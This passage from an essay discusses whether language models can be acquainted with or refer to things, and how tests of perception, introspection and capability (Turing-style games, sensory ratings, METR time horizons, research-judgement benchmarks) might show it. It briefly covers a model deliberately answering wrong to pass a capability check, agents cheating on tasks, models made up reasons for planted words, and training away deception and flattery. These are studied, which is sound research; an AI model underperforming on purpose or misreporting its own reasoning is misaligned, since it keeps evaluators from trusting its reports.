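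Lewis's account raises a different difficulty for Paul. If knowing what red is like consists in having certain abilities, she can't grant a model all of those abilities and then deny it the knowledge just because it has had no experience. She can still deny it to a text-only model, which can't recognise red because it can't be shown anything, but models with cameras are a harder case.

Chalmers rejects the claim that thought requires senses, which many critics of language models use to argue that these models, having no senses, can't think. He imagines a being that has never sensed anything and has no mental images, but judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and he argues that we should accept it as possible unless someone finds a reason not to. Avicenna proposed a similar thought experiment in the eleventh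 century, about a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still affirm that he existed.

Chalmers accepts that such a being's thoughts would have limits. It couldn't fully grasp the concept of red, know how to ride a bicycle, or think "that cup" about a cup in front of it. It probably couldn't think of Barack Obama except by description. If it could also read and write, it could pick up the name "Obama" from text, as people do from newspapers, and think about Obama himself. But its understanding of "red" would still be like Mary's before her release. Chalmers suggests that human concepts form two tiers, one derived largely from acquaintance with experience and the other based on the role concepts play in reasoning. A text-only model that could think would mostly have concepts of the second kind.

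A critic can object that Chalmers has only conceived of something that shuffles symbols and looks like a thinker from outside. Chalmers considers the possibility that thinking has a hidden nature that involves the senses, in which case his imaginary being only does something similar, which he calls "schminking". He finds no good evidence for such a nature and adds that schminking would be nearly as good as thinking. His reply is reasonable for arithmetic, where it is hard to see what the senses would add. It doesn't show that any actual language model thinks, and Chalmers doesn't claim that it does.

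### How words and vectors could refer

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words may refer to things for the same reason that people's words do. Suppose Luke reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. Gödel proved this, not Peano, and Luke knows nothing else about Peano. But Luke has still said something false about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through other people's uses to the man himself. The words in a model's training text also go back through people's uses to the things they refer to.

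They also use Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. People there use "water" for XYZ, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. So what a word refers to depends partly on which things its community has dealt with, not only on what speakers believe.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, accepts that history explains why our word "water" refers to H₂O and not XYZ, but objects that it can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not oxygen. Wherever people have encountered water, they have also encountered the oxygen in it, so both have the same place in the word's history, and something else must determine which one the word refers to. Saul Kripke, one of the philosophers Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, thought that a person who learns a name must *intend*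 to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that Putnam also required such intentions, and that it is controversial whether language models can have them.

The oxygen problem shows that history isn't the whole explanation, but the problem isn't specific to machines. People's intentions may have settled long ago what "water" refers to, and a model might inherit that reference. That depends on whether every new user of the word needs the intention or only the community as a whole does. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the approach more broadly and defend an internalist view, on which meaning depends on what is in the speaker's mind.

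A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how such a list could be about anything in the world. Linking it to other vectors, to images or to a database isn't enough, because the same question applies to those.

Philosophical theories of representation suggest two conditions for a state to represent a thing. The state must carry information about the thing through a chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have acquired, through learning or selection, a function that it can fail to perform. Smoke has no such function, so it can't be wrong about fire. Evolution selected certain cells in the visual system because they detect edges, so when one of them fires without an edge, its signal is wrong.

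Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text, just as most of us can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. The second condition is harder to meet because predicting the next word concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models can meet it through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rank a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind that rank highly. The developers usually tell these people to prefer truthful answers. On their account, this training gives the model the function of matching the facts, so a false answer counts as a failure.

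But people can reward only what they *believe* to be true. If they share a misconception, the training reinforces it, so the system's function might be to please them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a system can be wrong often and still represent the world, like a prey animal that often flees from predators that aren't there. That helps only if the system's function concerns the world. Training on results avoids this problem: when researchers rewarded a model according to the payoffs of coloured buttons, a bad choice lost it points whatever anyone believed.

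Reference doesn't require acquaintance, since a person who has only read about enriched uranium can refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly don't claim that language models know or understand anything. If they or Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a text-only model meets some of the requirements for singular thought but has none of the contact that the woman had with Lisbon.

### Cameras, recordings and prompts

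Many current models also take in images and sound, and some control robots, but these abilities don't guarantee that a model's representations refer to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, an early model that learned to match pictures with captions. They conclude that its vectors don't refer to the world, because nothing in its training gave it the function of representing the world correctly. They reach a similar conclusion about the language model in a robot system called SayCan, which split instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps. Its developers never adjusted the language model based on whether the robot succeeded. By contrast, an agent in a virtual room learned what "dax" referred to. It looked at an unfamiliar object, received its name, and earned a reward for later picking up the right object.

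A live camera clearly strengthens the case that a system has perceptual contact with objects. A robot reaching for one of two identical cups can track that cup as it moves, without relying on a description that fits only that cup. This comes close to thinking "that one", and it is better evidence of singular thought than anything a model could write about cups.

It is less clear whether a model trained on recordings could be acquainted with anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a *sensorigraph*, an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth, and a model that learns to continue such recordings. Suppose the woman in Lisbon had one. The model could reproduce her street, including the sound of the trams, but it would never have chosen a turning there and seen where it led. Most people would say it knew Lisbon in roughly the way that someone who had watched many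 films about the city would.

Chalmers asks why a model that receives camera images should have sensory experiences or concepts if a text-only model doesn't. Computers represent both images and text as sequences of numbers, and a powerful text-only model might do just as well with an image that someone had translated fully into text. Perhaps neither model can have such experiences or concepts, or perhaps the two kinds of input play different roles inside the systems. Chalmers tentatively leans toward a third answer, that reading the translated image might itself count as a kind of sensing.

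That answer sets a rather low bar for sensing. Mary could have received the colour of every point on a tomato as a table of numbers, and nobody thinks reading it would have shown her what red looks like. Chalmers can reply that Mary's brain handles numbers and colours in very different ways, whereas a language model may not. In any case, an ordinary caption isn't a full translation of this kind, because its writer has chosen what to mention.

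Even a text-only model encounters its own input directly, whereas it encounters Lisbon only through what people have written. Chalmers thinks that a being that could only think, read and write could still use "this" to refer to the text it received. If somebody wrote "I am conscious" to it, it could know that it had received those words, whether or not they were true. Russell similarly thought that people who never met Julius Caesar are at least acquainted with the look or sound of his name. A language model usually doesn't get even the look of the name. It receives words and pieces of words as numbers, so it may know the spelling of "Caesar" only by description.

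Even a thermostat has this kind of contact with the temperature of a room. The case would be more interesting if the model could single out parts of its input and think about them, such as the second "Caesar" in a sentence that contains two. A tester with a copy of the prompt can check whether the model picks out the right one. But a word processor's search function could pass the same check, so passing it is not evidence that the model is aware of the word.

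## Can conversation show whether a speaker has perceived what it talks about?

If a stranger says she has been to Lisbon, the obvious way to check is to ask her about it. She could have looked up the tram routes, but a tester might hope that only a visitor would know how slippery the pavements get in the rain. The psychologist French (1990) applied this idea to machines in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. French argued that the right questions would expose any machine that had not lived in the world as people do.

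### Flugblogs and teddy bears

French's interrogator prepares by polling people on 50 to 100 questions. She might ask them to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French expected people to dislike the first, because it calls up words like "ugh" and "blob", and to like the second, because it calls up "snugly" and "cuddly". In another version, people rate how well one thing would serve as another, such as pens as weapons or dry leaves as hiding places. The interrogator then puts the same questions to the two hidden candidates and decides that the one whose answers are closer to the poll's average is the human.

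French thought the answers come from a web of associations that people build up over a lifetime, mostly without noticing. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them. He imagined someone just like us except that her eyes were on her knees. She would have different associations with cycling and crowded hallways, and enough questions would reveal the difference. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he again argued that typed questions can detect even physical differences.

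Robert French didn't conclude that machines can't be intelligent. He compared the Turing test to a test for flight on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders certify that something can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so a helicopter fails.

The weak point in French's argument is his assumption about how a machine could get human associations. He considered programming them in by hand, or surveying people and storing the results, and rightly thought neither would cover every possible question. But people also leave traces of their associations in what they write. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to recover them with a program that searched 350 million web pages for words that occur together. It used a measure called pointwise mutual information:

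PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

This measure is positive if two words appear together more often than they would by chance. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, showed that the program failed on even simple questions because it ignored context and the relations between words. That is a fair criticism of counting, since many pages mention both radios and musical instruments but few are about playing a radio.

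Language models take account of context, and a current chatbot can explain why "Flugly" suits a teddy bear better than a film star. But French's paper has been online for years, and the chatbot has probably learned from it. A fair test would require inventing new words and polling people about them first. Whole conversations provide some further evidence. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported five-minute Turing tests in which interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Many of the interrogators made small talk, though, and French never said that small talk would be enough to identify a machine.

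French's scoring rule could also fail because any one person has some odd opinions about teddy bears, which make her ratings differ from the average. A model that has learned from millions of people may come closer to the average, and his interrogator would then pick it as the human.

### Posing as someone who sees

Sociologists at Cardiff University tried a similar test on people. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) used an *imitation game*, in which a judge who has some ability or experience questions two hidden people, one who shares it and one who only pretends to. The judge chooses the questions and tries to identify the pretender. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) reports later games with blind people and one in which he himself posed as a physicist.

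| Who pretended | What they pretended | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind people | To see colours normally | Judges couldn't tell them apart from people who did |
| People without perfect pitch | To have it | Judges could tell them apart from people who did |
| Blind people | To be sighted | Passed 86% of the time |
| Sighted people | To be blind | Passed 13% of the time |
| Harry Collins, a sociologist | To be a gravitational-wave physicist | Seven of nine judges couldn't tell; two took him for the physicist |

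(Someone with perfect pitch can name a musical note without hearing another note for comparison.) The 86% presumably includes games in which the judge couldn't decide, since picking the wrong person that often would be much worse than guessing.

Collins explains the pattern by who talks to whom. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who see colours normally and talk about them, and blind people have spent theirs among the sighted. Few sighted people spend much time talking with the blind, and people with perfect pitch are rare. Collins calls what the successful pretenders have *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to take part in it. He acquired his own over years of conversation with physicists, and he could answer their technical questions although he had never built a detector. (The rules of his game excluded mathematics.)

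Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, add a bolder conjecture, the *strong interactional hypothesis*, that in principle no test using only language could distinguish someone with enough interactional expertise from a practitioner. They say they didn't really believe it when they began the games with blind people, and were surprised not to find its limit. If the hypothesis is true, no conversation can show whether a speaker has perceived what she talks about.

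The games are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Most colour-blind people see some colours, so they can draw on experience as well as on conversation. The outcome also depends on the judge. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima pointed out that colour-blind judges have a good question to ask about traffic lights, because they know other people think colour-blind people read them by position. A judge with normal colour vision has seldom had to think about what colour-blind people get wrong. *A thousand words is worth a picture*, the reply by Collins and Evans (2016), accepts that the judge matters but says that a pretender still has to come up with plausible answers. That is true, but a better judge might still have caught more of the colour-blind pretenders.

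The games were also small, and some people played more than one role. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) kept the roles separate and gave everyone the same task. Eight blind and eight sighted people described what they think about when crossing a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Other people then judged the transcripts one at a time. Arsal and colleagues found evidence that people can pick up another group's tacit knowledge by spending time among its members.

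Collins did not expect computers to manage this. He argued that they can't be socialised, and in 2016 he still called fluent speech "a distant dream" for them. He also thought that outsiders would not acquire interactional expertise just by reading a field's journals. Language models have since become fluent mostly by reading, so either people need conversation for reasons that don't apply to models, or Collins underestimated how much of a practice is written down.

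### How blind people learn what things look like

Blind people can pass as sighted without knowing everything sighted people know. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what 20 adults blind from birth and a group of sighted adults knew about the appearance of animals. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed fairly well on everything except colour.

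This is odd if blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that the blind participants had mostly reasoned from an animal's kind and where it lived. For example, they would work out that a bat has the texture of a mammal but the shape of a bird. It is hard to work out an animal's colour this way.

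A later study by Kim and others asked blind and sighted people about colour itself. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes the questions, which included what colour a thing is, why it is that colour, and how likely two things of the same kind are to match. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people took part. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs would probably match in colour and that two cars might well not. The two groups gave similar reasons, and they reasoned similarly about objects they had never heard of.

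A tester trying to identify blind people would do better to ask for the colours of many ordinary things than for an explanation of colour. The same questions would be useless for a language model, which has read thousands of times that elephants are grey. A test that detects a lack of experience in people may therefore fail on a system that learns differently.

### Models on colours, tastes and movements

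Psychologists have now given language models something close to French's rating games. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had three OpenAI models rate how similar pairs of sensations are. People had seen, heard or tasted these things, but the models received only written specifications of them. For colours, these were the codes that web designers use, such as #FF0000 for pure red. Each prompt also contained three examples of human ratings. These are the highest correlations with people's judgements:

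| What the ratings compared | Correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Tastes | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Sounds of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group agreed with each other only at 0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch. When Marjieh and colleagues used GPT-4's colour ratings to make a map with similar colours close together, the result was the familiar colour wheel.

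However, the three highest correlations are all for sensations that a tester can specify with numbers. A colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could estimate how similar two colours are by comparing their codes. Mary could have done the same in her black-and-white room. The results show that a speaker can work out much of the structure of human perception from text and numbers, so knowing that structure is poor evidence that the speaker has perceived anything.

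Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found clearer limits. They asked four models about roughly 4,400 words and compared the answers with ratings from thousands of people. Some questions were about general features, such as how exciting a word is. Others were about the senses or movement, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it or by moving the torso.

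Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general features, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement. One would expect this pattern if text carries less information about bodies than about emotions. But GPT-4 produced all four of those results for the senses and both of those for movement. A tester who asked only about those four senses, out of the six in the study, would not have detected a difference between GPT-4 and people.

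Researchers disagree about how much images help. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were trained on pictures as well as text, and Xu and colleagues found that they matched people better on features related to vision. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, take this as evidence that vision adds something to what language provides. But GPT-4 was also a better model overall than GPT-3.5, and Marjieh and colleagues found that its advantage was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, where pictures should hardly matter. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was also trained on sound. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on pictures.

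All these models are now old, and a more recent experiment suggests that much of the gap came from how researchers asked. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. They then tested it on 1,572 words, measuring the distance between the ratings for every pair of words and correlating the model's distances with people's. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.58 and also improved the model's ratings of movement, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

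The training gave the model no sense of smell or touch. A couple of thousand ratings can't specify how every other word in the language relates to smell, so most of that information must already have been in the model, and the training taught it to use the information as people do. Some of it may have come from pictures, which GPT-4o mini can also process. Wu and colleagues write of steering models toward "more embodied, grounded patterns", but they changed only how well the model predicts what people say about their bodies. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped much less, which also suggests that the model had partly learned how to fill in the rating form.

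Models may still differ from people in other ways. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), they anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently. A tester might use that difference to tell them apart for a while, but once the results are public, a developer can train a model on them, as Wu and colleagues did.

### What a pass is worth

How much a pass shows depends on who else could have passed. Let *a* be the chance that an acquainted speaker passes a test and *u* the chance that an unacquainted one does. If a tester starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, then after a pass the probability that the speaker is acquainted is

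*a* / (*a* + *u*)

Suppose acquainted speakers pass a test 95% of the time and unacquainted speakers pass 10% of the time. If the probability that a speaker is acquainted starts at 50%, a pass raises it to 0.95 / 1.05, or about 90%. Now suppose the unacquainted speakers have learned so much from other people's testimony that they pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the probability only to 0.95 / 1.85, or about 51%, so the test provides almost no evidence of acquaintance, even though acquainted speakers pass as often as before.

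Collins found figures close to the invented 10% and 90% for sighted people posing as blind and blind people posing as sighted, respectively. The same kind of conversation can therefore be a good test of one group and a bad test of another.

Longer tests don't solve this. In the second case, a speaker would have to pass about 41 tests to bring the probability to 90% if the results were independent. They wouldn't be, because a model that has read enough to answer one question about the smell of rain has probably read enough to answer the next. Failing is somewhat more informative, since a single failure lowers the probability from 50% to 33%. But models also fail for reasons unrelated to experience, as Llama 3 did when researchers asked it which of two sentences was grammatical.

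*Who are you?* (2026) doesn't support relying on questions about a particular person's life to detect an AI, even though strangers haven't written about that life. In the study, an AI posed as a real person, and interrogators tried to pick out the genuine one. They chose the AI in 7 of 10 games when it competed with a friend of that person, and in 7 of 20 when it competed with the person himself. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, so the results don't show how good the AI was.

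Before the conversation starts, the tester of a text-only model already knows how developers trained it. This is much better evidence about whether it has perceived Lisbon than anything in its answers about the city's trams. Conversation could matter more when she doesn't know a system's history, or when the question is whether the system has conscious awareness, which no training record settles.

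### Keeping a system from human testimony

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a way to make unacquainted speakers fail again. Her AI Consciousness Test, developed with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, is about consciousness rather than perception, but it faces the same problem. Testers ask a system increasingly hard questions about ideas that seem to come easily to beings with inner experience, such as swapping bodies with someone or surviving the death of one's body. The strongest result would be for a system to come up with such ideas by itself. Because a system could copy these ideas from people, Schneider requires testers to keep it away from the internet and from human talk of consciousness while it develops.

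The isolation is meant to lower *u* in the formula. It rules out today's language models, because they learned from enormous amounts of text by people who constantly talk about their experiences. Deleting the word "conscious" from that text would achieve little, since novels, recipes and complaints about the weather are all full of descriptions of experience. A system that had read none of this might not know enough language to understand the questions. Testers could instead train a robot on input from its own camera and teach it just enough words to answer, but it would be difficult to choose words that don't reveal how people talk about experience.

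David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel raised another objection in 2021, which they call the *audience problem*. People want a test like Schneider's because they suspect that a machine might act conscious without being conscious, perhaps because it is built so differently from a brain. But anyone with that suspicion can apply it to the test too. If a machine without experience can discuss pain convincingly, perhaps it can also arrive at the idea of a soul. People who don't share the suspicion hardly need the test. Udell and Schwitzgebel still consider the test progress because it could persuade people with views in between, perhaps in combination with other tests.

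The audience problem is less serious for acquaintance in the ordinary sense. Suppose a robot with a camera says that oranges look more like tomatoes than like limes, without having heard this from anyone. Even a sceptic who denies that the robot has any experience of orange can't easily deny that it got the information through its camera.

### Reports of a state that the experimenter chose

An experimenter can also rule out testimony as the source of an answer by asking about an event too recent for anyone to have written about. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with models' internal states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He first recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, for example by comparing a model's activity on text in capital letters with its activity on the same text in ordinary type. He then added this pattern to the model's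 activity in an unrelated conversation, having told the model that he might do so, and asked whether it noticed anything.

When Lindsey added the pattern for capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. At the best setting, it detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It missed patterns that were too weak and produced nonsense when they were too strong. In 100 runs in which Lindsey added nothing, it never reported an injected thought.

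This is the reverse of the testimony problem. The model usually missed a state that was there, so its silence was weak evidence, but a report was good evidence. It had no false alarms in 100 runs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. With a detection rate of 20%, a correct report would then raise the probability that the state was present from 50% to at least 0.20 / 0.23, or 87%.

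Adding a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, so talk of shouting alone wouldn't show that the model had noticed anything. But Opus 4.1 said that it had noticed something before it named the concept, so it couldn't have found out by reading its own words. Lindsey also asked questions whose right answer was "no", and the added patterns did not make the model say "yes". Something in the model seems to have responded to the change itself. When researchers asked models about grammar, by contrast, the models could answer from what they had learned about English without consulting their own states.

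Lindsey doesn't claim that the model was conscious of the injected thought. A smoke alarm also responds to a state that someone else controls, and a fairly narrow mechanism for detecting unusual activity might explain the reports. The model had contact only with its own activity, so the experiment doesn't show whether it had any contact with loud noises.

In a further experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to its activity at an earlier point in the conversation, it more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for having said it. Its answer apparently depended on some trace of its earlier activity, but the reason was made up, and only Lindsey's record of what he had done could show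 that.

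## How can know-how and acquaintance be tested without relying on descriptions?

To test a system without relying on descriptions, a tester has to give it a task and see whether it succeeds. But a system can succeed without having the skill, or fail despite having it. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate both problems with Kevin, who is sorting Ming vases from forgeries. He may be good at spotting forgeries but make many mistakes because the room is badly lit. He may also make no mistakes, despite being unable to spot forgeries at all, if he has seen all the vases before and memorised which were genuine.

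### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried. This must hold across a suitable range of questions, but one set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt, is enough. Kevin can therefore have an ability even if he fails in bad lighting, because he would succeed in a better room, but a lucky guess doesn't show that he has it, because he couldn't rely on guessing.

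It is hard to tell when a model is trying to do a task. Harding and Sharadin don't assume that models have intentions, so they count a model as trying if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They suggest checking this by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, but not when she replaces "+" with "plus". A model told to always output 57 will give the same answer when the numbers change. The tester discards answers that fail the check and counts how many of the rest are right.

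Researchers used similar changes to show that BERT, an early language model, relied largely on simple rules to judge whether a conclusion follows from some premises. One such rule was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT had scored well on this task, but it did worse on new examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer.

The check can mislead a tester when a model gets things wrong on purpose. A model that always answers one more than the sum gives 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, however the question is worded. It passes the check for trying but is never right, so the tester would conclude that it can't add, although it could hardly be so consistent without being able to add. Harding and Sharadin could reply that it would succeed in other conditions, for instance if told to subtract one from its answer. They also accept that a tester may sometimes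 have to look inside a model to learn what it is doing.

Allowing any background conditions creates the opposite problem. Harding and Sharadin count any procedure that turns a question into an input as a prompting strategy. Such a procedure could work out the sum itself and add "Hint: 57" to the question. A model that only copied hints would answer correctly, and its answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording. The tester could detect this by giving a wrong hint.

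### Work that takes people hours

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced them, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times, using tools over many steps, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

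METR fits a curve to the agent's results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time the task takes people, and *h* and *b* are numbers estimated from the results. The agent's 50% time horizon is *h*, since the formula gives one half when *t* = *h*. The larger *b* is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* were 8 hours and *b* were 1, the agent would be likely to succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour ones.

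METR's typical long task is fixing a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An agent has to notice its own mistakes and recover from them, which Ryle thought distinguished a trained recruit from a drilled seal. But an average over many tasks doesn't show which skills an agent has. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

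The human times are also less certain than the curve suggests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

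*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, for AI agents, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Raising an agent's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

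By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with harder tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, but considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that a program can grade was still exponential.

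METR's tasks leave out learning on the job. They are self-contained so that people and agents start with the same information. METR compares the people who attempt them to new hires or freelancers, whereas an experienced employee knows the project, remembers earlier conversations, and has tacit knowledge of how things work there. One could test whether an agent acquires any of this by giving it twenty tasks in the same project and comparing its results on the last tasks with those of an agent that started afresh each time.

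Real work at an organisation requires more of this background. Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, where she works, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Newsroom America mentions a similar finding from OpenAI, whose models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. The employees' tasks were also harder, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to missing background. Because Epoch's tasks come from a single research organisation, they don't show how well the models would do a nurse's or builder's job.

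### Choosing between research proposals

An experienced researcher may see that a proposal is weak before she can say why. One way to test such tacit judgement is to show someone two proposals, ask which is better, and grade only the choice. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton did this with proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each one. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence in both scores, and treated that researcher's preference as the right answer. They also limited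 how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the right proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated how well human experts would do from the scores of researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person whose preference counted as right. Those scores matched that person's preference 77% of the time.

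Fable 5's result is weaker than it looks, because Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the highest score would have averaged about 60%. Fable 5 probably wasn't just guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored one proposal at a time. But TASTE is too small to show much about how well the best model judges.

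Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with judging research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

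The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. In the first round, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of the post that introduced *TASTE* doubted that the researchers had enough resources to give a considered opinion. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, so on many pairs there may have been no shared expert judgement to match. The 77% applies to pairs that one researcher found clear.

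### Agents that beat researchers' ideas

In the same month, AI agents did much better at a different part of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering agreement with users, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, averaged over several safety benchmarks so that a method had to improve all of them.

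For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop a method. They covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. The agents' methods also worked on benchmarks they hadn't seen and on larger models.

Models may be poor judges of research but good researchers. The best-known results come from different models, Fable 5 as a judge and Opus 4.8 as a researcher. But Opus 4.8 also took the TASTE test and scored no better than chance, so the contrast doesn't depend only on comparing two models.

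The tasks are too different to support the conclusion anyway. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If each of an agent's methods had a 5% chance of beating the human idea, at least one of 150 independent attempts would beat it more than 99.9% of the time. An agent can therefore succeed without knowing in advance which of its ideas are good, provided it can produce workable ones and the scores are reliable. Chen and colleagues make a similar point and don't treat the result as a direct comparison of people and agents. They pay about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher, so the ability to make many attempts is still an advantage.

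TASTE offered no such feedback, and its right answers came from people's opinions instead of results. A cleaner comparison of judgement and research could use Chen and colleagues' records. Their agents had to write a short paper on each method before seeing its score. A tester could show a model or a researcher two of these papers, ask which method worked better, and check the answer against the scores. The same model could then develop its own methods for the same problem, and their success would be measured by the same standard.

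### Testing one skill in three ways

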